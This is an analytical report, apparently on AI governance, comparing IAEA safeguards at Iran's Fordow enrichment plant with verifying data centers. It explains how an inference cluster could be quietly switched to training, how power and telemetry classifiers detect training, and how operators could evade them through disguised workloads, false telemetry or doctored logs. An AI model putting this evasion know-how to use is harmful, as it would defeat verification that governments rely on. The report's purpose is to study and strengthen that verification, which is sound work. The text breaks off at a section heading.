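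Iran changed the two IR-6 cascades at Fordow again in December 2024. On 2 December, it sent an updated DIQ under which it would feed them with uranium enriched to up to 20% instead of 5%. The agency asked Iran to wait until it had worked out and applied the necessary safeguards. The next day, inspectors saw preparations to install more pipework, and on 5 December Iran began using the new feed (Albright and Burkhard 2024, *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*).

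The product was still enriched to up to 60%, but AFP (2024) reported that the agency expected output to rise from 4.7 kg a month to more than 34 kg. Albright and Burkhard thought about 25 kg was more realistic. Iran had also brought to Fordow 145 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 20%, so inspectors had larger stocks of sensitive material to watch. They carried out temporary extra checks, and a week later the agency reported that Iran had agreed to more frequent and intensive safeguards at the plant (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*).

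In a reply that the IAEA circulated on 11 December, Iran's mission said the change was not significant because the enrichment level, the number of cascades and the plant's capacity had stayed the same. It considered its notice sufficient and called the agency's request to wait inconsistent with the Safeguards Agreement. It also said the agency had later withdrawn the request.

Iran has a point about the request, because Article 45 requires notice but does not mention the agency's consent. Its argument about significance is weak, because a change to the feed can matter as much as a change to the product. The agency estimated that Iran could now make 60% uranium at Fordow about seven times as fast.

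The following table compares the notice that Iran gave in the cases for which the agency published both dates.

| Change | Iran told the IAEA | Iran put it into effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz pilot plant: enrichment to 20% | 8 February 2010 | 9 February 2010 | 1 day |
| Natanz pilot plant: second cascade joined to the first | 10 March 2010 | 13 July 2010 | 125 days |
| Fordow: IR-6 cascades joined to make 60% uranium | 19 November 2022 | By 22 November 2022 | 3 days at most |
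| Fordow: IR-6 cascades joined differently | After the inspection of 21 January 2023 | 16 January 2023 | None |
| Fordow: IR-6 cascades fed with 20% uranium | 2 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 3 days |

The January 2023 change is the only one in the table that Iran made without notice. But for three of the other four, Iran gave the agency three days' notice or less, which was too little time to negotiate new measures or install equipment. In those cases, the main benefit of the declaration was that inspectors knew what to look for when they arrived.

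### Was five days fast enough?

In its February report, the IAEA wrote that the events "clearly indicate" its ability to detect and report changes at Iran's plants in a timely manner. The small amount of uranium involved supports this claim. At that winter's average rate, the two cascades made about 1.1 kg of UF6 in five days, containing a little under half a kilogram of uranium-235. That is less than 2% of the 25 kg that inspectors aim to detect within a month.

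Iran's larger stock of uranium enriched to 60% could have made five days more dangerous, but most of it was not at Fordow. In mid-February, inspectors verified about 70 kg (uranium mass) in storage at Isfahan, under seals and cameras. Iran would have had to move it to Fordow before using it there, and the agency would have had a good chance of noticing.

The agency's claim is harder to accept in general. Its inspectors returned on 21 January, five days after the change, and found the new connections still there. If Iran had restored the old ones after three days, the inspectors would have found the plant as declared, and the agency might have had strange particles in its swipe samples and no idea that the piping had changed. Reporting also took time, as the board learned of the change 16 days after it happened and of the particles 27 days after that.

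Grossi objected that Iran had made the change without telling the agency first. He wrote that this undermined the agency's ability to adjust its safeguards at Fordow and keep them effective. With notice, inspectors could have watched the work, taken samples before and after it, and perhaps sealed the valves that the new arrangement did not need. They might then have been able to tell whether the particles predated the switch. Instead, they had to rely on Iran for the date of the change and for much of the data on what had happened in the pipes.

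The inspections worked in January 2023, when inspectors soon discovered that Iran had not declared the change. Inspections can make prompt discovery likely, but they cannot force an operator to declare a change in advance. Iran failed to comply with its duty to declare, and the discovery did little to improve its compliance. Iran agreed to more inspections in February 2023 and to a first enrichment monitor at Fordow that spring, but it gave only three days' notice of its next major change to the same two cascades.

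At the rate the agency expected from December 2024, the cascades would make about 3.4 kg of uranium-235 in five days, seven times as much as in early 2023. They would need about five weeks to produce 25 kg, compared with about nine months at the earlier rate. An inspection schedule that was adequate in January 2023 would have left much less margin two years later, so the agency treated tougher safeguards as urgent.

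The December 2024 agreement lasted about six months, until the bombing stopped inspections at Fordow. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran wrote on 2 February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

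## How an inference cluster is switched to one large training job

Inspectors at Fordow found the new connections by looking at the plant. Switching a data center's AI chips from inference to training leaves much less to see, because most of the change happens in software.

Training computes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both consist largely of the same arithmetic, but they place different demands on the network that links the cluster's chips.

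### Separate copies and a single job

To serve users, an operator divides the chips into groups that each have enough memory to hold the model, then loads a copy onto every group. The copies answer requests independently. If one fails, the operator sends its users to another.

In a large training job, the groups also hold copies of one model, but these copies must stay identical. At each step, every group processes different text and calculates gradients, which are corrections to the weights. The groups exchange their gradients, average them and all apply the same correction before starting the next step.

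A slow or broken chip can therefore hold up the whole job. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated ordinary training on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Even with software that let training continue without the failed machines, the simulated cluster did useful work only 58% of the time. Real clusters are smaller, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the largest AI companies have clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

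### The steps of the switch

The operator first drains the chosen machines, which means sending them no new requests and letting them finish the ones in progress. Copies of the model on other machines take over the traffic, so the operator needs either spare capacity or a quiet time of day.

Next, the operator uses the cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, to reassign the machines to training. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and two Hong Kong universities. Aryl moves servers between an inference cluster and a training cluster "virtually", by changing which scheduler controls them, so nobody has to touch a machine.

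The operator then starts the same training program on all the machines as one job. The program gives each chip an ID number, a share of the model and a list of the chips it must exchange data with. Up to this point, the conversion has required only software changes.

Connecting the groups may require new hardware. The AI company Imbue built a training cluster of 4,088 Nvidia H100 chips in 511 machines. Each chip had its own network card, which could send and receive at 400 gigabits per second. A Cisco design has one network for traffic between chips and another for storage and management. An operator who serves users from a cluster like these already has the links for training, but one who bought only ordinary server connections might have to install network cards, cables and switches, which an inspector could see.

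Some operators can rearrange the links without touching a cable, so a photograph of the cables would look the same before and after. They use optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another with small mirrors. Google links blocks of 64 TPU v4 chips with these switches, so it can join many blocks for one job or split them up for several. Like the modified sub-headers at Fordow, the switches are already in place and make the next change quicker.

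Better software can also make up for a network that seems unsuitable. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters (weights) on shared public machines in Europe. People had thought this unfeasible, partly because of bottlenecks in the network links.

Last, the job loads its training text and starting weights, and saves checkpoints so that it can resume after an interruption. A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it includes the running averages that the training software uses to adjust each weight. Douillard, Rush and colleagues put its size at about three times that of the model. A checkpoint for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B would therefore be about 2.4 terabytes. An inference cluster rarely has to write files that large, so the operator may need faster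 storage.

To return the machines to users, the operator saves a checkpoint, stops the job and reloads the finished model.

### Gradients and text

The difference in network traffic can be very large. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated it for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming groups of 128 H100 chips. The model has 405 billion weights and as many gradients, each of which takes up two bytes. Meta's training run took about 6.2 seconds per step, so the traffic for each group is

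405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB per step

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

For inference, only text has to enter and leave the group. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens per second, which makes 40,000 for 128 chips. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 KB/s

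The gradients need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the text. Outgoing text needs even less, about 17 KB/s, because models generate text more slowly than they process it. Training text would not stand out either, at about 45 KB/s per group.

On these figures, a group of 128 chips, housed in 16 machines of eight, would need each machine to send and receive about 8 GB/s, or 65 Gb/s, to train a model. One 100 Gb/s network card per machine could carry that, and Imbue's cluster had 32 times as much capacity per machine. With only 1 Gb/s per machine, each exchange would take nearly seven minutes, while each step takes six seconds to compute, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

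An operator could instead use pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of the model in different groups. The groups then pass along intermediate results (activations) rather than gradients. This model's activations are about 33 KB per token. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, so neighboring groups would exchange about 85 GB/s in each direction, which is not much less than with gradients.

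The inference figure is less certain, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. They scaled it up from 16 chips because they found little public data on large inference clusters. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a much faster system, in which a machine with eight H100s could process 52,300 input tokens per second. At that rate, 128 chips would take in about 1.8 MB/s of text, 21 times the earlier estimate. The comparison is loose because the system ran DeepSeek's model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Compression would also shrink the text, probably to less than one bit per token according to Scher and Thiergart. Either way, ordinary gradient traffic is tens of thousands of times larger.

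### Training with rare exchanges

In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change in its weights, so the groups don't have to exchange gradients at every step. The groups can also compress what they send, for example by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest.

To allow roughly for such methods, Scher and Thiergart assumed that the groups would exchange data a hundredth as often and send a hundredth as much each time. That would leave about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. This is still about 150 times their estimate for text, but only seven times the rate in the LMSYS system.

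They obtained the allowance by multiplying results from separate experiments. DiLoCo had worked with 500 steps between exchanges on a model with 150 million weights, and it had done nearly as well as ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges on a model with 1.1 billion. The hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Nobody had shown that the two savings would combine fully in a large model.

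In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined them at a larger scale, training a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing (30 steps) with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model did better on some standard tests and worse on others, but was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this does not show that the method can match the best current models.

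Each participant sent only one in every 64 changes, using 14 bits for each change, including its position in the model. For 72 billion weights, that is about 2 GB per exchange. The paper lists connection limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Uploading 2 GB at the 110-megabit limit would take more than two minutes, so the limits may apply to each chip and not to a whole group of eight.

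With the same settings, a 128-chip group training Llama 3.1 405B would upload about 11 GB every 30 steps, or 60 MB/s. It would download more, because each participant collects everyone else's updates. Covenant-72B supports Scher and Thiergart's general point that the savings combine, but its settings need several times the bandwidth they allow. Exchanging updates less often would reduce the bandwidth needed, but might lower the model's quality.

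*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s between sites, while the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s, or 105 MB/s. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the method further by letting the groups' copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange.

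These models are small compared with the largest ones, and Covenant-72B used at least 160 chips at full participation, compared with about 16,000 for Meta's run. Even so, slow links between two groups are no longer good evidence that they are training separately. Companies have also trained large models at more than one site, and *multicluster training* notes that OpenAI confirmed doing so for GPT-4.5. A cap on network speed would have to allow text but block these much smaller exchanges.

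### Operators that share machines by day and night

Operators have an ordinary commercial reason to switch machines between inference and training, because demand for inference follows people's waking hours. In one ByteDance inference cluster of about 4,000 chips, demand at the daily peak in October 2020 was about 2.2 times the low point before dawn. Meanwhile, training jobs elsewhere in the company waited more than 50 minutes on average for machines.

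Aryl lent idle inference servers to training and took them back when traffic rose. Taking them back was harder because many of ByteDance's training jobs saved no checkpoints, so an interrupted job lost all its progress. Aryl therefore chose which servers to return to interrupt as few jobs as possible. Li and colleagues tested a prototype on 64 chips and simulated 15 days of the company's workload. In the simulation, Aryl increased use of the clusters by up to 26.9%.

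According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek used all its inference machines to serve users during the busy daytime hours and moved some to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its service occupied up to 278 eight-chip machines, and about 227 on average. The difference between the peak and the average is about 51 machines, or 410 chips, which is useful capacity but only about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

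Lending chips to a training job for short periods is more worthwhile when the groups of chips exchange data rarely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a day-night cycle in which a job always had four groups of chips and gained up to 12 more for part of the time. With all 12 extra groups, training finished 38% sooner under their method and 20% sooner under the ordinary one. With only one or two, ordinary training took longer than with no extra groups, because it had to stop while each added group received a copy of the model. Under the new method, the other groups kept training during the transfer.

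A cluster that starts training at midnight may therefore be following its normal routine. An inspector would need to know what the operator had declared, as with a commercial enrichment plant that changes its product for a customer. The number of chips and the length of the job would matter too, since borrowing 400 chips for a night is very different from running a job that occupies the whole building for months.

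### Inference that needs fast links

The traffic comparison assumed that each copy of the model fits inside one group, but some operators spread a copy across more than one. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a few of its many specialized parts, called experts. The system LMSYS describes placed these experts across 12 machines with 96 chips in all. Activations have to travel between machines as each token moves through the model, so the operator needs a fast network just to answer users.

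If an operator split Llama 3.1 405B between two groups and processed 40,000 tokens per second, the activations passing between the groups would amount to about 1.3 GB/s, a hundred times Scher and Thiergart's allowance for low-communication training. An inspector who saw only the volume of traffic might mistake this legitimate inference for training, and might miss a real training job that used much less. Each group therefore has to contain a whole copy of the model for a comparison of its external traffic with the allowance to be of much use.

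Pictures and video cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A group that sent thirteen 1 MB images per second would reach the same 13 MB/s.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing.

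An operator might use 9,000 chips to generate attempts and 1,000 to update the weights. An inspector who examined the 9,000 would find separate copies of a model producing text and would correctly call this inference, but all 10,000 chips would be used to train one model. Whether this breaks a limit on large training jobs depends on whether the limit counts the computing used to generate text. Scher and Thiergart raise the same difficulty for models that train on text from other models, where updating the weights could become a small part of the total computing.

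One difference from an ordinary service is that the generating machines need new weights as training proceeds. Sending all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B to a group every hour would average 225 MB/s, more than 2,500 times the rate for incoming text. The group would still send out only text. Daily updates would need about 9 MB/s, which is easier to overlook. Companies also load new weights into their public services when they release a new version, but seldom every hour.

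### Chips built for inference

If an inference cluster had chips that could not train a model efficiently, the operator would have to replace them before the switch, and inspectors could count the new chips as they were delivered. Training needs extra memory for the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and often more precise arithmetic, so a designer can save money by leaving these out of an inference chip. Microsoft presented its Maia 200 in January 2026 as a chip for inference. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the measures that governments could rely on only if developers started work on them early.

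Weaker chips have so far not prevented inference clusters from being used for training. ByteDance's inference clusters mostly had Nvidia T4 chips, which are much less powerful than the V100s it used for training, yet 21% of its training jobs could run on any type of chip. The company only had to make the batches small enough to fit in the T4's memory. DeepSeek served its users on the powerful H800, with the same number formats it used in training, so its machines needed no change. Google DeepMind has also combined two generations of TPU in one training job without making the resulting model worse.

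A cluster whose chips were really unable to calculate gradients could not simply be switched from inference to training. It could still generate the attempts for reinforcement learning while a smaller number of ordinary chips, possibly in another building, updated the weights.

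## Experiments that tell training from inference by power and telemetry

A chip calculating gradients and updating weights to train a model draws power in a different pattern from one answering requests. Workload classification uses outside measurements to infer what kind of job a chip is running. Two studies published in 2026 identified the job correctly about 97% and 98% of the time. But they tested between one and eight chips at a time, and in a data center with thousands of chips the remaining errors could add up to many false alarms.

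### Why training leaves a trace

To answer a request, a chip runs text through the model in a forward pass. Training also begins with a forward pass, then adds a backward pass to compute the gradients and an update to apply them to the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a million tokens therefore takes about three times as much computation and energy as reading them.

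An inspector still can't tell training from inference with an electricity meter alone. A chip that reads three million tokens does about as much work as one that trains on one million, and the inspector doesn't know how many tokens went in. The energy used per calculation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to work out how much undeclared computation could be consistent with a power record. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could do at full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips calculate faster in some number formats than in the declared one. It fell to about 6% only when inspectors had much more than a meter, including the ability to rerun the declared work.

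The pattern of power over time is more useful than the total for telling training from inference. Each training step includes a weight update, which mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly at every step. Inference has a different pattern. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded an AMD chip running a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The chip spent about a second reading the prompt (prefill) and about two more generating text (decode), and its power draw was very different in the two phases.

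Prefill is harder to distinguish from training than decode is, because prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends much of its time waiting for memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants of ordinary non-training workloads on an H100, including prefill. In 101 of them, the ratio of computation to memory traffic was in the range typical of training.

### A probe on the power cables

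Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. Like the OLEM on its pipe, it takes a physical measurement from outside, and an inspector could own it.

The researchers chose 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and recorded each one ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle, ten times each, for a total of 930 recordings.

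The classifier was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It classified each recording as training, inference or not AI work. It used 30 features of the signal's shape, such as how the power was spread across frequencies, and ignored the overall level. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on models that were not in its training data, and it classified 97% of the recordings correctly. Labeling every recording "training" would have scored 55%, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

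The classifier was still right about 95% of the time when the probe took only about 38,000 readings a second. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's weights and even users' text, so operators might find a slower probe easier to accept. The study did not test how much less a slower probe would reveal.

The experiment's main weakness is that its inference recordings cover only prefill, when the chip reads prompts. They leave out decode, when the chip generates text, even though decode is a large part of serving users. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill resembles training more closely than decode does. But a classifier trained without decode recordings may not recognize decode.

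Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, which was the easiest part of training to recognize. If each training step had taken 6.2 seconds, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, at least 19% of five-second recordings would have contained no complete update.

### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari needed no probe because Nvidia chips already report telemetry, a stream of readings about their own condition. They read nine counters once a second, covering how busy the processor and memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data going to and from the host computer. Reading them doesn't slow the chip or expose the model's weights or training text.

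The study covers 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Another random forest classified 30-second stretches of readings as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

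Inspectors would sometimes meet a type of chip that was missing from the classifier's data. Rahman and Tajdari tested this case by fitting the classifier to eight types of chip and trying it on a ninth, leaving out each type in turn. It was right every time for eight of the nine types, though its data probably included many of the same programs running on other chips. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips. Inspectors would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, which they could make in advance on their own chips.

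In both studies, detection fell for some deliberately disguised workloads, in the worst cases to below 50%.

### Protecting the readings

Telemetry is only as trustworthy as the software that reports it. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider doesn't control the host computer, so the provider can read the counters itself. An operator that owns the chips controls all the software on them and could report false readings or resend old ones. A better classifier would not solve this, because its input would not come from the current job.

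According to Rahman and Tajdari, the chip would have to let the monitoring software read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter. It would also have to sign the readings so that nobody could replace them on the way to the inspector. The machine would have to check at startup that the monitoring software was genuine. Their accuracy figures assume all three protections. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant parts do not yet exist.

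A probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably keep watch on site. Inspectors might also use a few external meters to check the telemetry. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power the chip reported with a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary work, the wall reading rose by about 97 watts for every 100 watts the chip reported.

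### 306 false alarms in each round

Suppose that a data center has 10,000 chips, all doing inference, and an inspector classifies one 30-second stretch of telemetry from each. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the expected number of false alarms is

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

If the inspector repeated this continuously for a day, there would be 2,880 rounds and about 880,000 false alarms. The following table shows one round in which some of the chips are training.

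| Chips training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 0 | 100% |

When only 100 of the 10,000 chips are training, three out of four alarms are false, even though the classifier is about 98% accurate. A small error rate on the other 9,900 chips produces more false alarms than the 100 training chips produce correct ones.

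The total can still show the inspector that something has changed, but not which chips to examine. If the errors on different chips are independent, the number of false alarms will typically vary by about 17 from one round to the next, the square root of 10,000 × 0.0306 × 0.9694. A hundred training chips would raise the total from 306 to about 402, an increase of more than five times the usual variation.

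To find the chips that were training, the inspector could wait for three alarms in a row on the same chip. The chance of three false alarms in a row on one chip would be 0.0306³, so the inspector could expect about 0.3 such cases among 10,000 chips. About 97% of the chips that were training would be flagged all three times.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a rule of this kind with a probe on one H200. The monitor raised an alarm only after flagging three of five successive readings. It detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is a rough estimate, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the declared work.

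### When every chip causes the same error

These calculations are too optimistic if the errors have a common cause. Thousands of chips in an inference cluster may run the same model with the same software, so a classifier that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. An average error rate of 3% could mean that the classifier misreads about 3 chips in every 100 at every data center, or that it misreads every chip at 3 data centers out of 100 and none at the rest. At those three, repeating the test or testing more chips would not help.

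Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, each trained on a different set of examples. Kimpson tested both on recordings of prefill from a small model with 168 million weights. One version flagged 2.4% of the readings as training, and the other flagged all of them. An inspector could not have told from the versions themselves which result to expect. Some operators run prefill on separate machines, so a cluster with 3,000 prefill chips might produce 3,000 false alarms in every round.

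Kimpson's own monitor instead learns from recordings of the operator's declared work, made on the chip it will monitor, and flags anything that looks different. This is like comparing the pipes at Fordow with the design information questionnaire. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, and the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

The reference recordings have to cover every workload the operator declares. When Kimpson left out prefill, the monitor flagged all of it. The recordings also have to cover several days, because a monitor whose reference came from a few minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Inspectors can at least understand and correct the error that a missing workload causes. But a company that serves many models under changing traffic would have to supply far more recordings than Kimpson needed for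 one small model on one chip.

### From one chip to a whole cluster

When thousands of chips train one model, their power draw falls together each time they stop to exchange gradients. This is the most distinctive sign of a large training job, and an experiment on a single chip cannot show it because a chip working alone has no gradients to exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that one A100 drew about 370 watts while training and that its draw changed by only a few watts within each step.

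The difference grows with the size of the cluster. If the power of each of 10,000 chips varies by 200 watts at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by about

200 W × √10,000 = 20 kW

If the chips vary in step, the total varies by

200 W × 10,000 = 2 MW

A meter on the building's power supply might therefore detect large training jobs without classifying individual chips. It could also show that the chips were working together. A chip-level classifier would not distinguish 10,000 chips training one large model from 10,000 chips each training a small one, and it might label most of the chips in a reinforcement learning job as inference. Network taps can also show which chips are working together.

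Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests, on eight chips in one machine, only begin to address this. They detected at least 99.6% of the training they spread over several chips. But those chips exchanged data over short links inside the machine, and the pauses may be quite different when thousands of machines exchange gradients over a cluster network. They also did not test a service with many simultaneous users, which is what an inference cluster normally runs. The false-positive rate for such a service could be higher or lower than the 3.06% they reported.

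### Power swings in real data centers

Companies have seen these power swings in working clusters but have published few exact measurements. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta data center with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. They write that the swings can threaten grid stability and damage equipment when one training job uses most of a cluster, but they do not say how many megawatts the swings reached.

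Other estimates vary. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. This assumes that every chip drops from 700 watts to its idle level of about 100 and that the power supplies are 90% efficient:

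(700 W − 100 W) / 0.9 × 100,000 ≈ 66.7 MW

Kimpson and colleagues assume that power drops by only about 30% during gradient exchange. If the larger figures are typical, training would be easier to detect than in their study. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create similar patterns, which would also make training easier to tell from inference.

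Kimpson and colleagues had no access to a large data center's power records, so they simulated them. Their software divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a cycle that stands out in successive pieces. It allows the cycle to speed up or slow down gradually, as it does when chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady training runs, but only 23% when the frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second. The new method detected at least 96% at every amount of drift they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

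There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three a day for the whole data center. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number by combining the evidence from successive periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, they got three false alarms.

The method needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Meta's rack power supplies average their readings over a full second, and its monitoring system records a value only every few seconds. So inspectors would probably need their own meter even if they trusted the operator's records.

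The simulation also covers only training jobs with cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. Meta's 6.2-second steps for Llama 3.1 405B would repeat only about 0.16 times a second. Inspectors could search for slower cycles by analyzing longer stretches of the record.

Large batches of inference can produce a regular cycle, and so can the chips' own power controls, so a regular cycle does not prove that a data center is training a model. If such a cycle lasted all day, successive alarms would have the same cause, and combining them would make the inspector more confident in the wrong answer. A steady reading does not prove inference either, because companies already smooth out the swings from training to protect the grid.

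The biggest gap is the lack of real data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which supplied the simulation's model of training, cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of inference and did not check it against measured power records. They plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but as of October 2026 they did not have the equipment.

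## Declarations, network limits and inspections for data centers

IAEA inspectors have a description of what a plant is supposed to be doing, in its design information questionnaire (DIQ), whereas a classifier that infers a chip's job from its power draw usually works without one. Several researchers have proposed giving data center inspectors a similar description, limiting the cluster network, and installing equipment that keeps records between visits. Governments have not made agreements based on these proposals, and no international agency inspects data centers in this way.

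### What operators would declare

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework that the IAEA uses. Companies would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

- Did the operator really run the jobs it declared?
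- Do those jobs comply with the rules?
- Did the declared clusters also run anything undeclared?
- Are there any large clusters that nobody has declared?

An operator who secretly switches an inference cluster to training has to deceive inspectors on the first question or the third, either by describing the training as inference or by not reporting it. The fourth question matters because an operator will choose the easiest way to cheat, and good monitoring of declared clusters does not help inspectors find a hidden one.

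A declaration of use would reveal much more than a DIQ because it would include the model's weights, training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors test this material on secure computers that release only the result. Suppose an operator declares that 2,000 chips served a certain model for a week. Inspectors could pick a few minutes of that week at random, rerun the same requests on a secure computer and check that the answers match. They would learn whether the declaration was true for those minutes without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart call this partial re-running and think it would be difficult because both sides would have to trust the data center that did it.

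Inspectors could then add up the chips' time, much as they add up uranium-235 at an enrichment plant. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are equivalent to about 970 chips running all month, which is too few for a large training job. But the same shortfall at ten data centers would be equivalent to about 9,700 chips, and some training methods can combine chips at different sites, so inspectors would need to add up the shortfalls for the whole country.

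### Counting chips and checking logs

The simplest inspections could begin almost immediately. In Scher and Thiergart's plan, each country reports where its AI chips are. Inspectors visit to count them, check a random sample against the register and install cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes chips. New chips would be easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody has a central record of them.

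Counting chips would not reveal a switch to training, just as counting centrifuges at Fordow would not have revealed the new connections between the two IR-6 cascades in January 2023. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors also look for signs of tampering and read logs that the chips keep of their own activity. They think inspections will probably need such logs to detect unauthorized training, but note that operators could evade inspections by doctoring the logs.

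Several treaties offer precedents for inspecting data centers. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections at short notice when one country suspects another of violating it. Inspectors could also stay at a data center permanently.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspectors' visits as established but invasive, and video tours as somewhat less invasive and less well established. A video tour could confirm that the chips were in the building but would reveal little about what they were computing.

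A visit would be more useful if inspectors could briefly see the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector use the code to confirm that a chip is doing inference while recording its power draw. Later, the inspector would need only the power readings, and would ask questions if they no longer matched the recording. Kimpson's monitor uses the same idea, learning from recordings of declared work, but has so far been applied to only one chip.

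Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three are security features inside the chips, taps on the network and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

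### A speed limit between groups of chips

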